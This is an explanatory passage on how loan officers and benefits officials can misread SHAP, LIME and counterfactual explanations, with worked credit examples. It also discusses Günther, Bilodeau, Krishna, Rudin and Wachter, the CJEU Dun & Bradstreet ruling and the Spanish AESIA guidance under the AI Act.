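The applicant has both late payments and debt, and the baseline is a person with neither. If late payments are added first, they raise the risk from 5 to 15 per cent, which is 10 points, and debt then adds 35. If debt is added first, it adds 5 points and late payments then add 40. Late payments therefore receive the average of 10 and 40, which is 25 points, and debt receives the average of 35 and 5, which is 20. These sum to 45 points, the difference between the applicant's risk of 50 per cent and the baseline's 5. Shapley values always add up to this difference, a property known as efficiency or completeness, which makes the chart look like a full account of the score.

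Real systems usually replace the imaginary problem-free person with the average over a set of past applicants. Suppose that 60 per cent of them had neither problem, 20 per cent had only high debt, 10 per cent had only late payments and 10 per cent had both. Their average risk is 11.5 per cent. To find the score for late payments alone, the software gives everyone the applicant's late payments and leaves their debts unchanged. Since 30 per cent have high debt, the result is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 50, or 25.5 per cent. The same step for debt alone gives 18 per cent. Late payments now receive 23 points and debt 15.5, which add up to the 38.5-point difference between 11.5 and 50. Both bars are shorter than before, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

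This version is called interventional SHAP, and according to Günther and colleagues it is the one people mainly use in practice. It can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the model's scores for them affect the bars. The alternative, observational SHAP, avoids this by averaging only over people who resemble the applicant in the facts already fixed. However, if a model uses income but not the postcode, the postcode can still get a bar because it helps to predict income. A loan officer might then wrongly conclude that the model uses the postcode.

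### Reading the bars

The first chart shows that the model puts this applicant's risk 45 points above that of a person with neither problem, and that late payments account for 25 of those points, averaged over the two possible orders. Loan officers are more likely to conclude, wrongly, that the risk would be 25 points lower without the late payments.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 20 per cent, and the applicant proves that the late payments were the bank's booking error. The loan officer subtracts 25 from 50, gets 25 per cent and refuses the loan. But according to the table, the model gives someone with high debt and no late payments a risk of 10 per cent. Removing the late payments cuts the risk by 40 points, so the applicant should have been approved.

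The two figures differ because the facts interact. Separately, late payments add 10 points and debt adds 5, but together they add 45, so 30 points arise only when both are present. The Shapley value splits these 30 points equally, which gives late payments 25 points in total and debt 20. However, if either problem disappears, all 30 points disappear.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the provider compares the applicant with someone who has high debt too, the starting risk is 10 per cent. Late payments then receive 40 points and debt receives 0, since debt is the same for both people. The arithmetic is correct. Clearing the debt would still cut the risk from 50 to 15 per cent, but a loan officer who sees a zero next to debt could easily conclude that it played no part. The provider's instructions for use should therefore state the baseline, because nobody can interpret these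 bars without it.

Günther and colleagues (2026) describe other mistakes, using the example of a doctor who sees SHAP values for a patient's risk of heart disease. The doctor may assume that similar patients have similar values, although in a complex model even very similar patients can have values with opposite signs. The doctor may also see in a plot of many patients that the value for age rises with age, and conclude that an older patient would have a higher predicted risk. In one of the paper's plots, the values for age appeared to rise, but the model's prediction fell when only this patient's age was raised. Changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features, which the plot for age does not show. A loan officer who compares the bars of two applicants of different ages could make the same mistake.

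These difficulties disappear if the model is additive, meaning that each fact contributes an amount that does not depend on the others. Suppose late payments always add 10 points and debt always adds 5, so that someone with both problems has a risk of 20 per cent. Late payments then receive 10 points whichever fact is counted first, and removing them cuts the risk by 10 points, so the loan officer's natural reading is correct. Günther and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect models used in practice to be additive throughout.

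Even if the reader understands a bar perfectly, it describes only the model. It does not show that paying off debt would make the applicant more reliable, or that the 50 per cent is accurate.

### When methods disagree

The main alternative to SHAP for data in tables is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and has the model score each one. It then fits a linear formula to these scores, giving more weight to the copies closer to the original, and the coefficients are the explanation.

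The two-fact example has only four possible people. If all four count equally in the fit, late payments get a coefficient of 25 and debt 20, the same as in the first SHAP chart. If the person with neither problem counts for almost nothing, because that person is furthest from the applicant, the coefficients approach 40 and 35. Whoever sets up LIME has to decide how quickly the weights fall with distance, and in this example that choice can put the coefficient for late payments anywhere between 25 and 40.

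Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, investigated how often feature attribution methods give conflicting results. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used these methods in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One described a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for refusing and another counted it as a reason against. Almost all accepted that the numbers would differ, because the methods measure different things, but they expected the methods to agree on which facts matter most, their order of importance, and whether each counts for or against the outcome.

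Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. These include feature agreement, the share of the top facts that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, which counts only the shared facts that hold the same position in both. If one chart lists late payments, debt and short employment, and another lists debt, late payments and age, feature agreement is two thirds and rank agreement is zero. The researchers compared six methods, including LIME and a common form of SHAP, on data such as German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty facts about each. The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on a dataset of criminal defendants with seven facts about each. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because more facts allow more possible rankings. Disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, a simple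 model that adds up weighted facts.

Some disagreement is expected because the methods don't all measure the same quantity. The two-pixel example in the section on heat maps showed that a model can be very sensitive to an input that contributed little to the score. The gradient methods in the comparison fell into two groups that agreed internally but disagreed with each other, probably because one group measures sensitivity and the other measures contribution. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being faulty, but a loan officer still needs to know which quantity the chart shows.

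Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When the common form of SHAP disagreed with another method, participants often chose it, possibly more because it was popular than because it was accurate.

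A loan officer will probably never see explanation methods disagree, because a commercial system would normally show one chart from one method. The provider chooses that method and should be able to justify the choice. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods that agree can still mislead users in the same way.

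### What the numbers reveal about a model

The mistakes described so far come from reading SHAP values carelessly, but two mathematical results suggest that even a careful reader can infer little from these values when the model is complex.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. It is linear if, in a model with no interactions, each fact receives the attribution it would receive on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, one of the heat-map methods from the previous section.

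Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide between two claims about a credit-scoring model, for instance that slightly raising an applicant's income would raise the score or that it would lower it. Any decision rule has one success rate when the first claim is true and another when the second is true. A coin flip is right half the time in both cases, so its two rates add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the possible models are varied enough, no rule that uses only a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total. Their proof shows that two models can behave in opposite ways near an applicant and still receive the same attribution, because the attribution also depends on how the model scores people quite unlike the applicant.

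The reason is clear in a model that uses only the amount of debt. Suppose the average predicted risk is 8 per cent and this applicant's is 20 per cent. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference, so debt gets +12 percentage points, however the risk varies between the two points. If the risk curve dips just beyond the applicant's debt, a little more debt would lower the predicted risk, although the attribution is positive. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a family of simple curves with one input. For a curve drawn at random from the family, the attribution had the wrong sign with a probability between 25 and 50 per cent.

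A Shapley value of zero can also mislead. Suppose a model gives ordinary applicants a risk of 10 per cent, or 20 per cent if they have just started a job. It gives students 30 per cent, or 20 per cent if they have just started a job. When a student in a new job is compared with an ordinary applicant at 10 per cent, the new job adds 10 points if it is counted before student status and subtracts 10 if it is counted after. The average is zero, so the new job's bar is zero. Yet without the new job, the same student's risk would be 30 per cent instead of 20. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results.

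The theorem concerns guarantees over all possible models, so it could be too pessimistic about the models that people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard tabular and image datasets. They picked 20 test cases and varied one input at a time within 10 per cent of its range to see how the model responded. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing, both on whether to raise or lower an input and on whether the model was sensitive to it. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The experiments show that the problem also occurs in trained neural networks, though they do not directly cover the tree-based models that are popular for tabular data.

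Günther and colleagues (2025) asked what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the score. Suppose an auditor knows that the bank's model belongs to a certain family, such as decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. One applicant's score rules out every tree that would have scored that applicant differently, and a useful explanation should rule out more. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it makes the set of remaining models less complex, measured by how well those models can fit random labels. If they can still fit any random labels, the set is as varied as before and the explanation has revealed nothing general about the bank's model.

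By this test SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can treat those people as special cases and score everyone else in any way. With twenty facts about an applicant, SHAP supplies only twenty equations for more than a million unknown averages, one for every possible group of facts, so the values determine little about the model.

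SHAP is informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth, as long as one measures complexity on enough data points. This helps providers of simple models, but it helps less when providers combine hundreds of trees, as many do. Such a combination is equivalent to a single tree of limited depth, but the limit can run into the thousands. SHAP is also uninformative for additive models if the contribution of each fact can jump freely. It then gives the exact contribution of this applicant's income, but the contribution of an income one euro higher could be completely different.

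Günther and colleagues conclude that attributions for complex models are meaningless unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable, and they find it hard to imagine that the AI Act would accept them in their current form. The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, because it allows for very strange models, and a bank that trains its model in the ordinary way and checks its behaviour is unlikely to end up with one. But the chart does not show that the bank has avoided such a model, so the provider has to establish this separately.

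### What defenders of SHAP can reply

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents small models in which a fact that is irrelevant to the prediction receives a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, which may even receive zero. These are exact values, so better computation would not help. One defense of SHAP is that relevance and Shapley values may simply be different measures of importance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and answers that advocates had justified the use of Shapley values with stronger claims, including that a fact with no influence on the prediction receives zero.

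The objection is correct, since a Shapley value is a well-defined average and 25 is the right average in the loan example. But it does little to justify showing the chart to a loan officer, who wants to know which facts the decision depended on and what would happen if one of them were wrong. If SHAP measures something else, the provider needs to explain how a loan officer should use it.

A better reply is that SHAP works under conditions that a provider can check. Günther and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that SHAP values become informative if the provider can also show that they barely change among similar people. They also prove that if each value depends almost entirely on its own fact within some group of similar people, the model is nearly additive for that group, and the natural reading of the bars is nearly correct. A model can meet this condition for some applicants and not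 for others, so a provider could test it for each case and, where it fails, withhold the chart or warn the loan officer, for instance on an explanation card. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticizes the method but accepts that the values have a clear interpretation in some narrow settings.

When two facts interact strongly, a provider can also give them one joint attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single facts can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated facts, and proposes attributing to groups instead. In the loan example, one bar of 45 points for "late payments together with high debt" would be accurate and would not lead anyone to subtract 25.

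Attributions may also be more useful to developers than to overseers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats them as signals to use alongside other checks, and a survey described in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) found that organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. A developer who sees the postcode among the largest attributions in thousands of refusals has a reason to investigate. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the developer should then change the postcode and rerun the model, since SHAP performed close to random guessing when used to tell whether a model is sensitive to an input. A provider can also deliberately make attributions misrepresent a model, so a harmless-looking chart does not show that the model is harmless.

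The same check would help the loan officer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. For the booking error, the loan officer needs only one query, for the same applicant without the late payments. A button that runs this query is an interpretation tool in the sense of Article 14(4)(c), and the loan officer can understand its result, 10 per cent, without training in game theory. The button cannot replace an overview, because twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, but the loan officer usually has only one or two specific doubts about a file.

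### Using a model that needs no explanation

The four-row table of risks was easier to understand than any of the charts that explained it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use interpretable models like this in the first place. For credit, such a model might be a scorecard that adds a few points for each fact, or a short list of rules. The loan officer can recalculate the score, see the effect of a correction, and notice if the model ignores something important.

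Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because they cannot be completely faithful to the model. If an explanation always matched the model, one could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader doesn't know which one. It may also reach the same predictions from different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, and an explanation that cites race because race is correlated with both.

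Rudin also argues that opaque models make oversight harder when decision-makers know things that are not in the database, as they often do. A loan officer may know that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. On a scorecard, the officer can see whether income from a new job counts and roughly how many points it would add, but with an opaque model it is hard to say how far this knowledge should lower the 50 per cent. An opaque score also makes input errors harder to notice. If a system needs 130 entries and people mistype one in a hundred, more than half of all forms contain an error.

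Contrary to the usual objection, Rudin argues that simple models need not be less accurate than complex ones, at least for structured data with meaningful features, which is what credit files mostly contain. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. A model with three rules, based on age and past offences, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts that needs more than 130 factors.

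There is less evidence for lending. Rudin reports that she had not encountered a high-stakes application that required a black box, though her work had included financial risk assessment. This is one advocate's experience, and a bank would want figures for its own applicants. If a simple model makes the wrong decision in one more case out of a hundred than a black box, a bank with 100,000 applications a year makes 1,000 more mistakes, some of them refusals of people who would have repaid. A provider can measure the difference by training both kinds of model on the same past loans.

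*Interpretable Machine Learning* describes Rudin's proposal that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use a black box without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The Act contains no such rule. Such a proof would be very difficult, and "any interpretable model" is so broad a category that a regulator would have little to check the proof against. A more workable rule would require the provider to document a serious attempt to build a similarly accurate interpretable model.

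Interpretable models do not suit every task. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy, which is why researchers developed post-hoc explanations. Each fact about a borrower has a meaning of its own, unlike the pixels of an X-ray. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but she thinks designers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. MedicalPatchNet, which scores an X-ray square by square, is an example. Rudin also acknowledges that there is no general definition of an interpretable model. A scorecard with 300 lines is technically transparent, but no loan officer can keep it in mind. A simple format does not guarantee careful reading either. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting the models'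 mistakes.

For credit scoring, Rudin's case for simple models seems stronger than the objections. The data come in a form that suits simple models, the overseer has little other information for checking a score, and the explanations for complex models are hardest to interpret when they are most needed. A provider who chooses a complex model anyway should be able to say how much more accurate it is and how loan officers will check an individual score.

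### What the Court of Justice requires for applicants

A refused applicant needs an explanation for a different purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on such explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

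The agency told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally in her score. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient because it did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, rejected her request to enforce it. She went to court again, and an expert appointed by that court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also thought she should receive a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

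*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, summarises the Court's ruling on how companies must explain automated credit assessments. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

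The word "actually" requires a faithful explanation, so an account that does not match how the agency produced the score would not meet the standard, however clear or plausible it is. The Court's suggestion about variations is difficult to follow with SHAP. The applicant in the loan example would want to know that the risk falls from 50 to 10 per cent without the late payments, but the chart shows 25 points for them. The bank would have to rerun the model to give the right answer, or offer advice such as "raise your balance". The Court did not make information about variations compulsory. A bank could also explain a scorecard by showing the applicant's points on each line.

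Trade secrets do not release a company from the duty to explain. If it believes an explanation would reveal them, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A national law may not exclude access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake, as the Austrian law did. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, interprets the ruling to mean that an agency need not publish its algorithm but must explain it.

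The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it does not define what a loan officer must be able to understand under Article 14 of the AI Act. The right to an explanation that it concerns applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. A bank whose loan officers almost always follow the score may therefore owe applicants this explanation, even though a person signs each refusal. If loan officers weigh the score against the rest of the file, the bank has a better argument that the GDPR right does not apply, in which case the applicant would have to rely on Article 86 of the Act.

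## Counterfactual explanations in benefit and loan decisions

Like the loan officer, an official who confirms an AI system's proposals on family benefits has a file, a proposal and little time. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses such a case to illustrate Article 14 in a guide revised on 10 December 2025. For point (c), it lists three measures: explaining the system from the general to the particular, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals, such as telling the official that the family would have received aid if its monthly income had been 100 euros lower.

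AESIA goes further than the Act by presenting these measures as necessary for meeting point (c). Its guide is not binding, and the agency wrote it to help companies until the harmonised standards arrive.

### What the Spanish guides tell providers to show

The agency's example is an invented system that predicts a family's risk of social exclusion, decides whether the family qualifies for aid and sets a range for the amount. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so the system is high-risk. In a companion guide on transparency, AESIA (2025) says the counterfactuals should show why the system produced one result instead of another, or in what circumstances the result would have been different.

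The deployer knows the data and the purpose, so it decides which counterfactuals it needs and lists them in a requirements document. The provider builds the tools that produce them and writes a manual on how to obtain them. This division of work seems sensible, since a software company cannot know which details in a benefits file are often wrong.

Officials should be able to examine the system at three levels: the overall criteria for granting aid, the decisions on groups of similar families, and the decision on each family. The group level lets them check whether the system treats similar families alike. After a refusal, the system should also show which values of the criteria would have qualified the family for aid.

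Families should get a similar answer through a web portal. In AESIA's example, a family learns that it would have qualified if its application had included a dependent person whom the system detected in the family. This information is at least as useful to the official, who could correct the file before signing the refusal. However, the family and the official cannot always see the same text. AESIA warns that the reasons given to a family should not contain detailed financial information about the whole household, because some of it may be private to one member. For example, "You would have received aid if your daughter earned less" would reveal the daughter's finances to her parents.

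The guides are less clear about how much the official decides. In the guide on human oversight, AESIA requires an official to validate every proposed amount against the family's economic and social information. But in an introductory guide that describes the example systems, AESIA (2025) says the system directly determines both access to aid and the amount. The two descriptions are consistent only if the validation is a formality, in which case no explanation would make much difference.

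### How software finds a counterfactual

The previous section described a button that reruns the credit model without the late payments. To use it, the loan officer has to know which change to try. With a counterfactual explanation, the loan officer specifies the result, and the software looks for a change that would produce it.

In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns 50,000 dollars a year and has 4,000 dollars in her current account. The bank refuses the loan because her balance is too low, and suggests that she raise it to 14,000 dollars before reapplying.

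Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this type of explanation for automated decisions. They define a counterfactual as a statement of the score the model would have returned if certain facts had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values differ from the real ones as little as possible. The reader does not need to know how the model works, and anyone with access to the model can check the statement by running the model once with the new values. In this narrow sense, a correct counterfactual is always faithful, which is an advantage over heat maps and SHAP charts.

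Developers train many models by adjusting the weights until the scores fit the training data. To find a counterfactual, the software keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data instead:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the real applicant, $x'$ is the altered one, $f_w$ is the model with weights $w$, and $y'$ is the loan officer's target score. The first term is large when the altered applicant's score is far from the target, and the second is the distance between the altered applicant and the real one. The number λ determines how much this gap in score counts. The software solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target.

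Suppose the applicant needs 10 more points, and each additional 1,000 dollars in her account adds one point and one unit of distance. With λ at 0.1, the best compromise is a balance of 9,000 dollars, which is close to her real balance but leaves her 5 points short. With λ at 1 the best balance is 13,500 dollars, and with λ at 10 it is 13,950. These balances approach 14,000 without reaching it, so a provider could give her a figure that still leads to a refusal. To prevent this, the software should round the figure up and run the model again before displaying it.

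### Deciding what counts as a small change

The formula doesn't specify how to measure distance, and the choice can change the advice. Suppose the applicant would also get the loan with an income of 62,000 dollars. She would need to raise her balance by 10,000 dollars or her income by 12,000, so the balance is the smaller change in dollars. But incomes usually vary more than account balances, so the income change may be smaller relative to the typical variation.

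Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the fact's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people typically differ:

$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The MAD is the median of people's distances from the group's median. If five customers have balances of 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 9,000 and 20,000 dollars, the median is 5,000 and the distances are 4,000, 3,000, 0, 4,000 and 15,000, so the MAD is 4,000. It would still be 4,000 if the richest customer had 200,000 dollars, because a few unusual people do not distort the measure. If the MAD for income is 10,000, the change in balance now has a distance of 2.5 and the change in income a distance of 1.2, so the same model would lead to the advice to earn more.

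The formula adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones so that the counterfactual changes few facts about the applicant. Suppose one unit of balance adds 5 points, one unit of income adds 4, and the applicant needs 10 more points. Minimizing the sum of squared changes gives an increase of about 1.2 units of balance and 1.0 of income. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes gives an increase of 2 units of balance and no change in income, which is easier to explain.

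Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect of the distance measure on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. They asked what would have to change for a student to have an average predicted grade. For one student with a good forecast, the answers were:

| | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| Real student | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Counterfactual, plain squared distance | −1.6 | 45.9 |
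| Counterfactual, squared distance adjusted for spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |

Grades have a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a change to an impossible negative grade average counts as small under an unscaled distance measure. This mistake is obvious, but an official who sees that a family would have received aid with an income 300 euros lower cannot tell whether a more sensible measure would have led to a different fact.

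The same kind of search can make image classifiers fail by finding changes to a photograph that people can barely see but that lead to a completely different label. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual has to be a possible case as well as a close one, and that counterfactuals are therefore not yet reliable for images. The method is better suited to files with a few meaningful facts, although a search can still produce an impossible case, such as a family with more children than members.

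### Which facts may change, and how many answers to give

Applicants cannot change their age, so a provider will usually stop the software from changing it in counterfactual explanations. This is sensible for applicants, but it can hide a fault in the model from an overseer.

In the law school example, the data recorded race as 0 for white students and 1 for black students, and at first the software returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues then allowed only 0 or 1 and kept whichever result was closer to the student's original data. Every counterfactual for a black student now changed the student's race to white, and none for a white student changed race. The predictions for the black students therefore depended on their race. If the developers had locked the race field because nobody can change their race, the counterfactuals would not have shown this.

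Race may have influenced a decision even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which the decision depends. Wachter and colleagues consider statistics on many decisions a better way to find systematic bias. An official who compares groups of similar families, as AESIA suggests, is therefore more likely to notice discrimination than one who reads individual counterfactuals.

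There are often several ways to reverse a decision. In the two-fact credit model of the previous section, removing either the late payments or the high debt would have turned the refusal into an approval. If the loan officer sees only "you would have received the loan without the late payments", debt appears not to matter. The word "because" makes this worse, since "refused because the balance is too low" sounds like a complete reason but may describe only the change that the distance measure favoured.

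Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals where this is more informative than giving only the closest one. A single counterfactual may concern a correct record that the applicant can't change, such as a past bankruptcy, even though a higher balance would have been enough. The software can often find different counterfactuals by starting the search from different random points. Two or three seem reasonable for a loan officer, who needs time to check each one.

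### Three assumptions behind the advice to save 10,000 dollars

The applicant with 4,000 dollars plans to raise her income to 55,000 dollars and save 5,000 a year, so that she will have the required 14,000 when she is 34. Günther and colleagues point out that her plan depends on assumptions that the bank's statement does not support.

She assumes that a balance above 14,000 dollars, or a higher income, would not lead to another refusal. She also assumes that other facts can change without affecting the result, since she will be two years older when she reapplies. Finally, she may assume that similar people get similar advice, so a friend of about the same age, income and balance would also get the loan after saving about 10,000 dollars.

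All three can fail even if the counterfactual is correct. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest, a popular method that combines many decision trees and can produce a very irregular boundary between approval and refusal. The following invented results show how such a model could treat the applicant and her friend:

| Case | Age | Income | Balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
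| Applicant today | 32 | 50,000 | 4,000 | Refused |
| Applicant with the suggested balance | 32 | 50,000 | 14,000 | Approved |
| Applicant who saves more | 32 | 50,000 | 20,000 | Refused |
| Applicant two years later | 34 | 55,000 | 14,000 | Refused |
| Friend today | 33 | 48,000 | 4,500 | Refused |
| Friend after saving 10,000 | 33 | 48,000 | 14,500 | Refused |

The bank's statement covers only the first two rows, and it is correct about both. The other rows could arise if a few past customers with those combinations of age, income and balance failed to repay, and the forest learned to refuse applicants very similar to them. Banks may rarely use a model this strange, but the reader cannot tell from this explanation, or from a SHAP chart, whether the bank has done so.

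A loan officer who relies on the explanation can make the same mistakes. For example, the officer might informally approve the friend because a similar customer needed only 14,000 dollars, or think the model generally treats a higher balance as a sign of lower risk.

### When the advice is stable

Günther and colleagues turn the three assumptions into conditions that a provider can check. Let f be the model's score and t the approval threshold. Within a set of approved applicants, the model is monotonic in a fact if raising that fact by any amount for anyone in the set keeps f at or above t.

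A counterfactual is stable if there is a range of values around it in which every applicant would get the loan. With lower limits l and upper limits u for all the facts, this means

$$f(x) \ge t \quad \text{for all } l < x < u$$

where the counterfactual $x_C$ lies inside the limits. It is stable around the input if the same change works for everyone close to the real applicant $x_0$:

$$f(x) < t \le f\bigl(x + (x_C - x_0)\bigr) \quad \text{for all } l < x < u$$

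In words, everyone in the range is currently below the threshold, and everyone reaches it after the change that the explanation suggests.

They prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability reveals nothing robust about how the model behaves. Either kind is enough to make it informative. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because one could claim it for a set that contains only the counterfactual itself. A provider also has to state how large the stable range is, since advice that holds after a change of two dollars but not two hundred is formally stable but useless in practice.

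These conditions conflict with the aim of finding the smallest possible change. An applicant with exactly 14,000 dollars is on the threshold, and losing even a few points elsewhere would mean another refusal. In the example where each 1,000 dollars adds one point, advice to raise her balance to 16,000 dollars would leave 2 points to spare. If the model simply adds up points, she could then lose up to 2 points by growing older or changing jobs and still get the loan, and a friend who is up to 12 points short would also get it after saving the same 12,000 dollars. A higher balance would only add points. Advice based on a slightly larger change can therefore be better, and providers should include a margin.

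With a simple model, the provider can read the stable range directly from the rules. Günther and colleagues trained a decision tree on a German credit dataset. One refused applicant would get a loan by opening a savings account and saving 100 Deutschmarks. This advice stays valid if the applicant saves more, regardless of their housing situation or other credits, but not if they open a checking account. Other changes, such as a new job, may also invalidate it. Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings receive the same advice.

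The condition about the checking account is odd, and a loan officer who sees it should ask the provider why having an ordinary bank account could lead to a loan being refused. The officer would not have known to ask this from the counterfactual alone. An explanation card prints these limits beside the advice, so the overseer can learn more about the model from the stable range than from the counterfactual.

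AESIA recommends decision trees and linear regression for the benefits system. It rejects neural networks because they would make the system harder to understand for a gain in accuracy that might not matter. The simpler models also make counterfactuals safer, because an official can usually rely on the natural reading of a counterfactual from a linear model and can look up the exceptions in a small tree.

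### Advice that expires

An applicant may need two years to make the change that a counterfactual explanation suggests, and the bank may have replaced the model by then. Wachter and colleagues limit the promise of a different decision to the current model, but an applicant who reads "you are suggested to increase your balance to 14,000 dollars" could easily take it as a commitment. If many applicants follow the same advice, a high balance may no longer distinguish people who repay, and a bank that retrains its model on their data may give it less weight.

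Also, changing one fact about a person in practice usually changes others. A person who changes jobs for a higher salary has a shorter period of employment, and a person who takes a second job has less time for a dependent relative. Günther and colleagues cite several papers on such unexpected effects, including work by König and colleagues from 2025. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested calculating changes in income and career together, so that the altered applicant could exist.

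Other researchers cited by Günther and colleagues found that a counterfactual can fail if it is altered slightly, that similar applicants can get different explanations, and that a developer can deliberately train a model to have unstable counterfactuals. The last result means that a provider could give every refused applicant correct advice while the model treats some groups worse, so an auditor should test the advice on people similar to the applicant as well as the applicant.

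Some of these problems matter much less to an overseer, who has to judge today's decision with today's model and doesn't need to predict the applicant's future.

### What an official can use a counterfactual for

A refused family, which may be entitled to an explanation under Article 86, can use a counterfactual as advice on what to do next. The official deciding whether to sign the refusal can use the same calculation to see how close the case was and which fact to check.

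A counterfactual explanation can help an official decide what to check by showing how far an applicant was from a different decision. If a family with a monthly income of 1,210 euros would have received aid at 1,200, an incorrect payslip or a one-off bonus could account for the difference, so the official should check the income before signing. If the family would have received aid only at half its income, a small error in that figure would not change the result.

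The distance to the nearest counterfactual does not measure how likely the decision is to be wrong. A model that has learned to disadvantage single parents may refuse them by a wide margin, and all the counterfactuals for those refusals will then be far away. The distance also depends on how the provider chose to measure it and on which facts the software may change. A refusal may look clear-cut only because someone entered the wrong number of dependants and the software could not change that field.

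Providers should therefore set up the search differently for the family and the official. The software should change only what the family can influence when it explains a decision to them, but for the official it should change anything in the file that could be wrong, including age, household size and the date of the application, by amounts typical of errors. AESIA's missing dependant is an error of this kind. The software could also show the official which protected characteristics, if any, would alter the result, though this would not be reasonable advice for a family.

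Officials also need counterfactuals when a benefit is granted. AESIA's examples concern refusals, but Wachter and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations for positive decisions too. A payment that depends on a single doubtful entry deserves a check as much as a refusal does, and the family that receives it has no reason to challenge it.

A counterfactual can also make a wrong refusal look better justified than it is. "Income 10 euros above the limit" sounds like a rule, but the model may have no fixed income limit and may have treated this family more strictly because of its postcode. An official who sees only this explanation has no reason to look further. Several counterfactuals, or a comparison with a similar family from another district, would give the official a chance to notice the effect of the postcode.

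### What user studies have measured

There is much less evidence on how people read counterfactuals than there is mathematical work on them. Günther and colleagues derive their three assumptions from an imagined applicant and leave to future research how often real readers make these assumptions and whether stating the limits prevents this. They cite one relevant experiment, in which VanNostrand and colleagues (2024) examined how lay users understand different types of counterfactual. Regional counterfactuals, which give a range of values that would lead to approval instead of a single point, were easier to understand.

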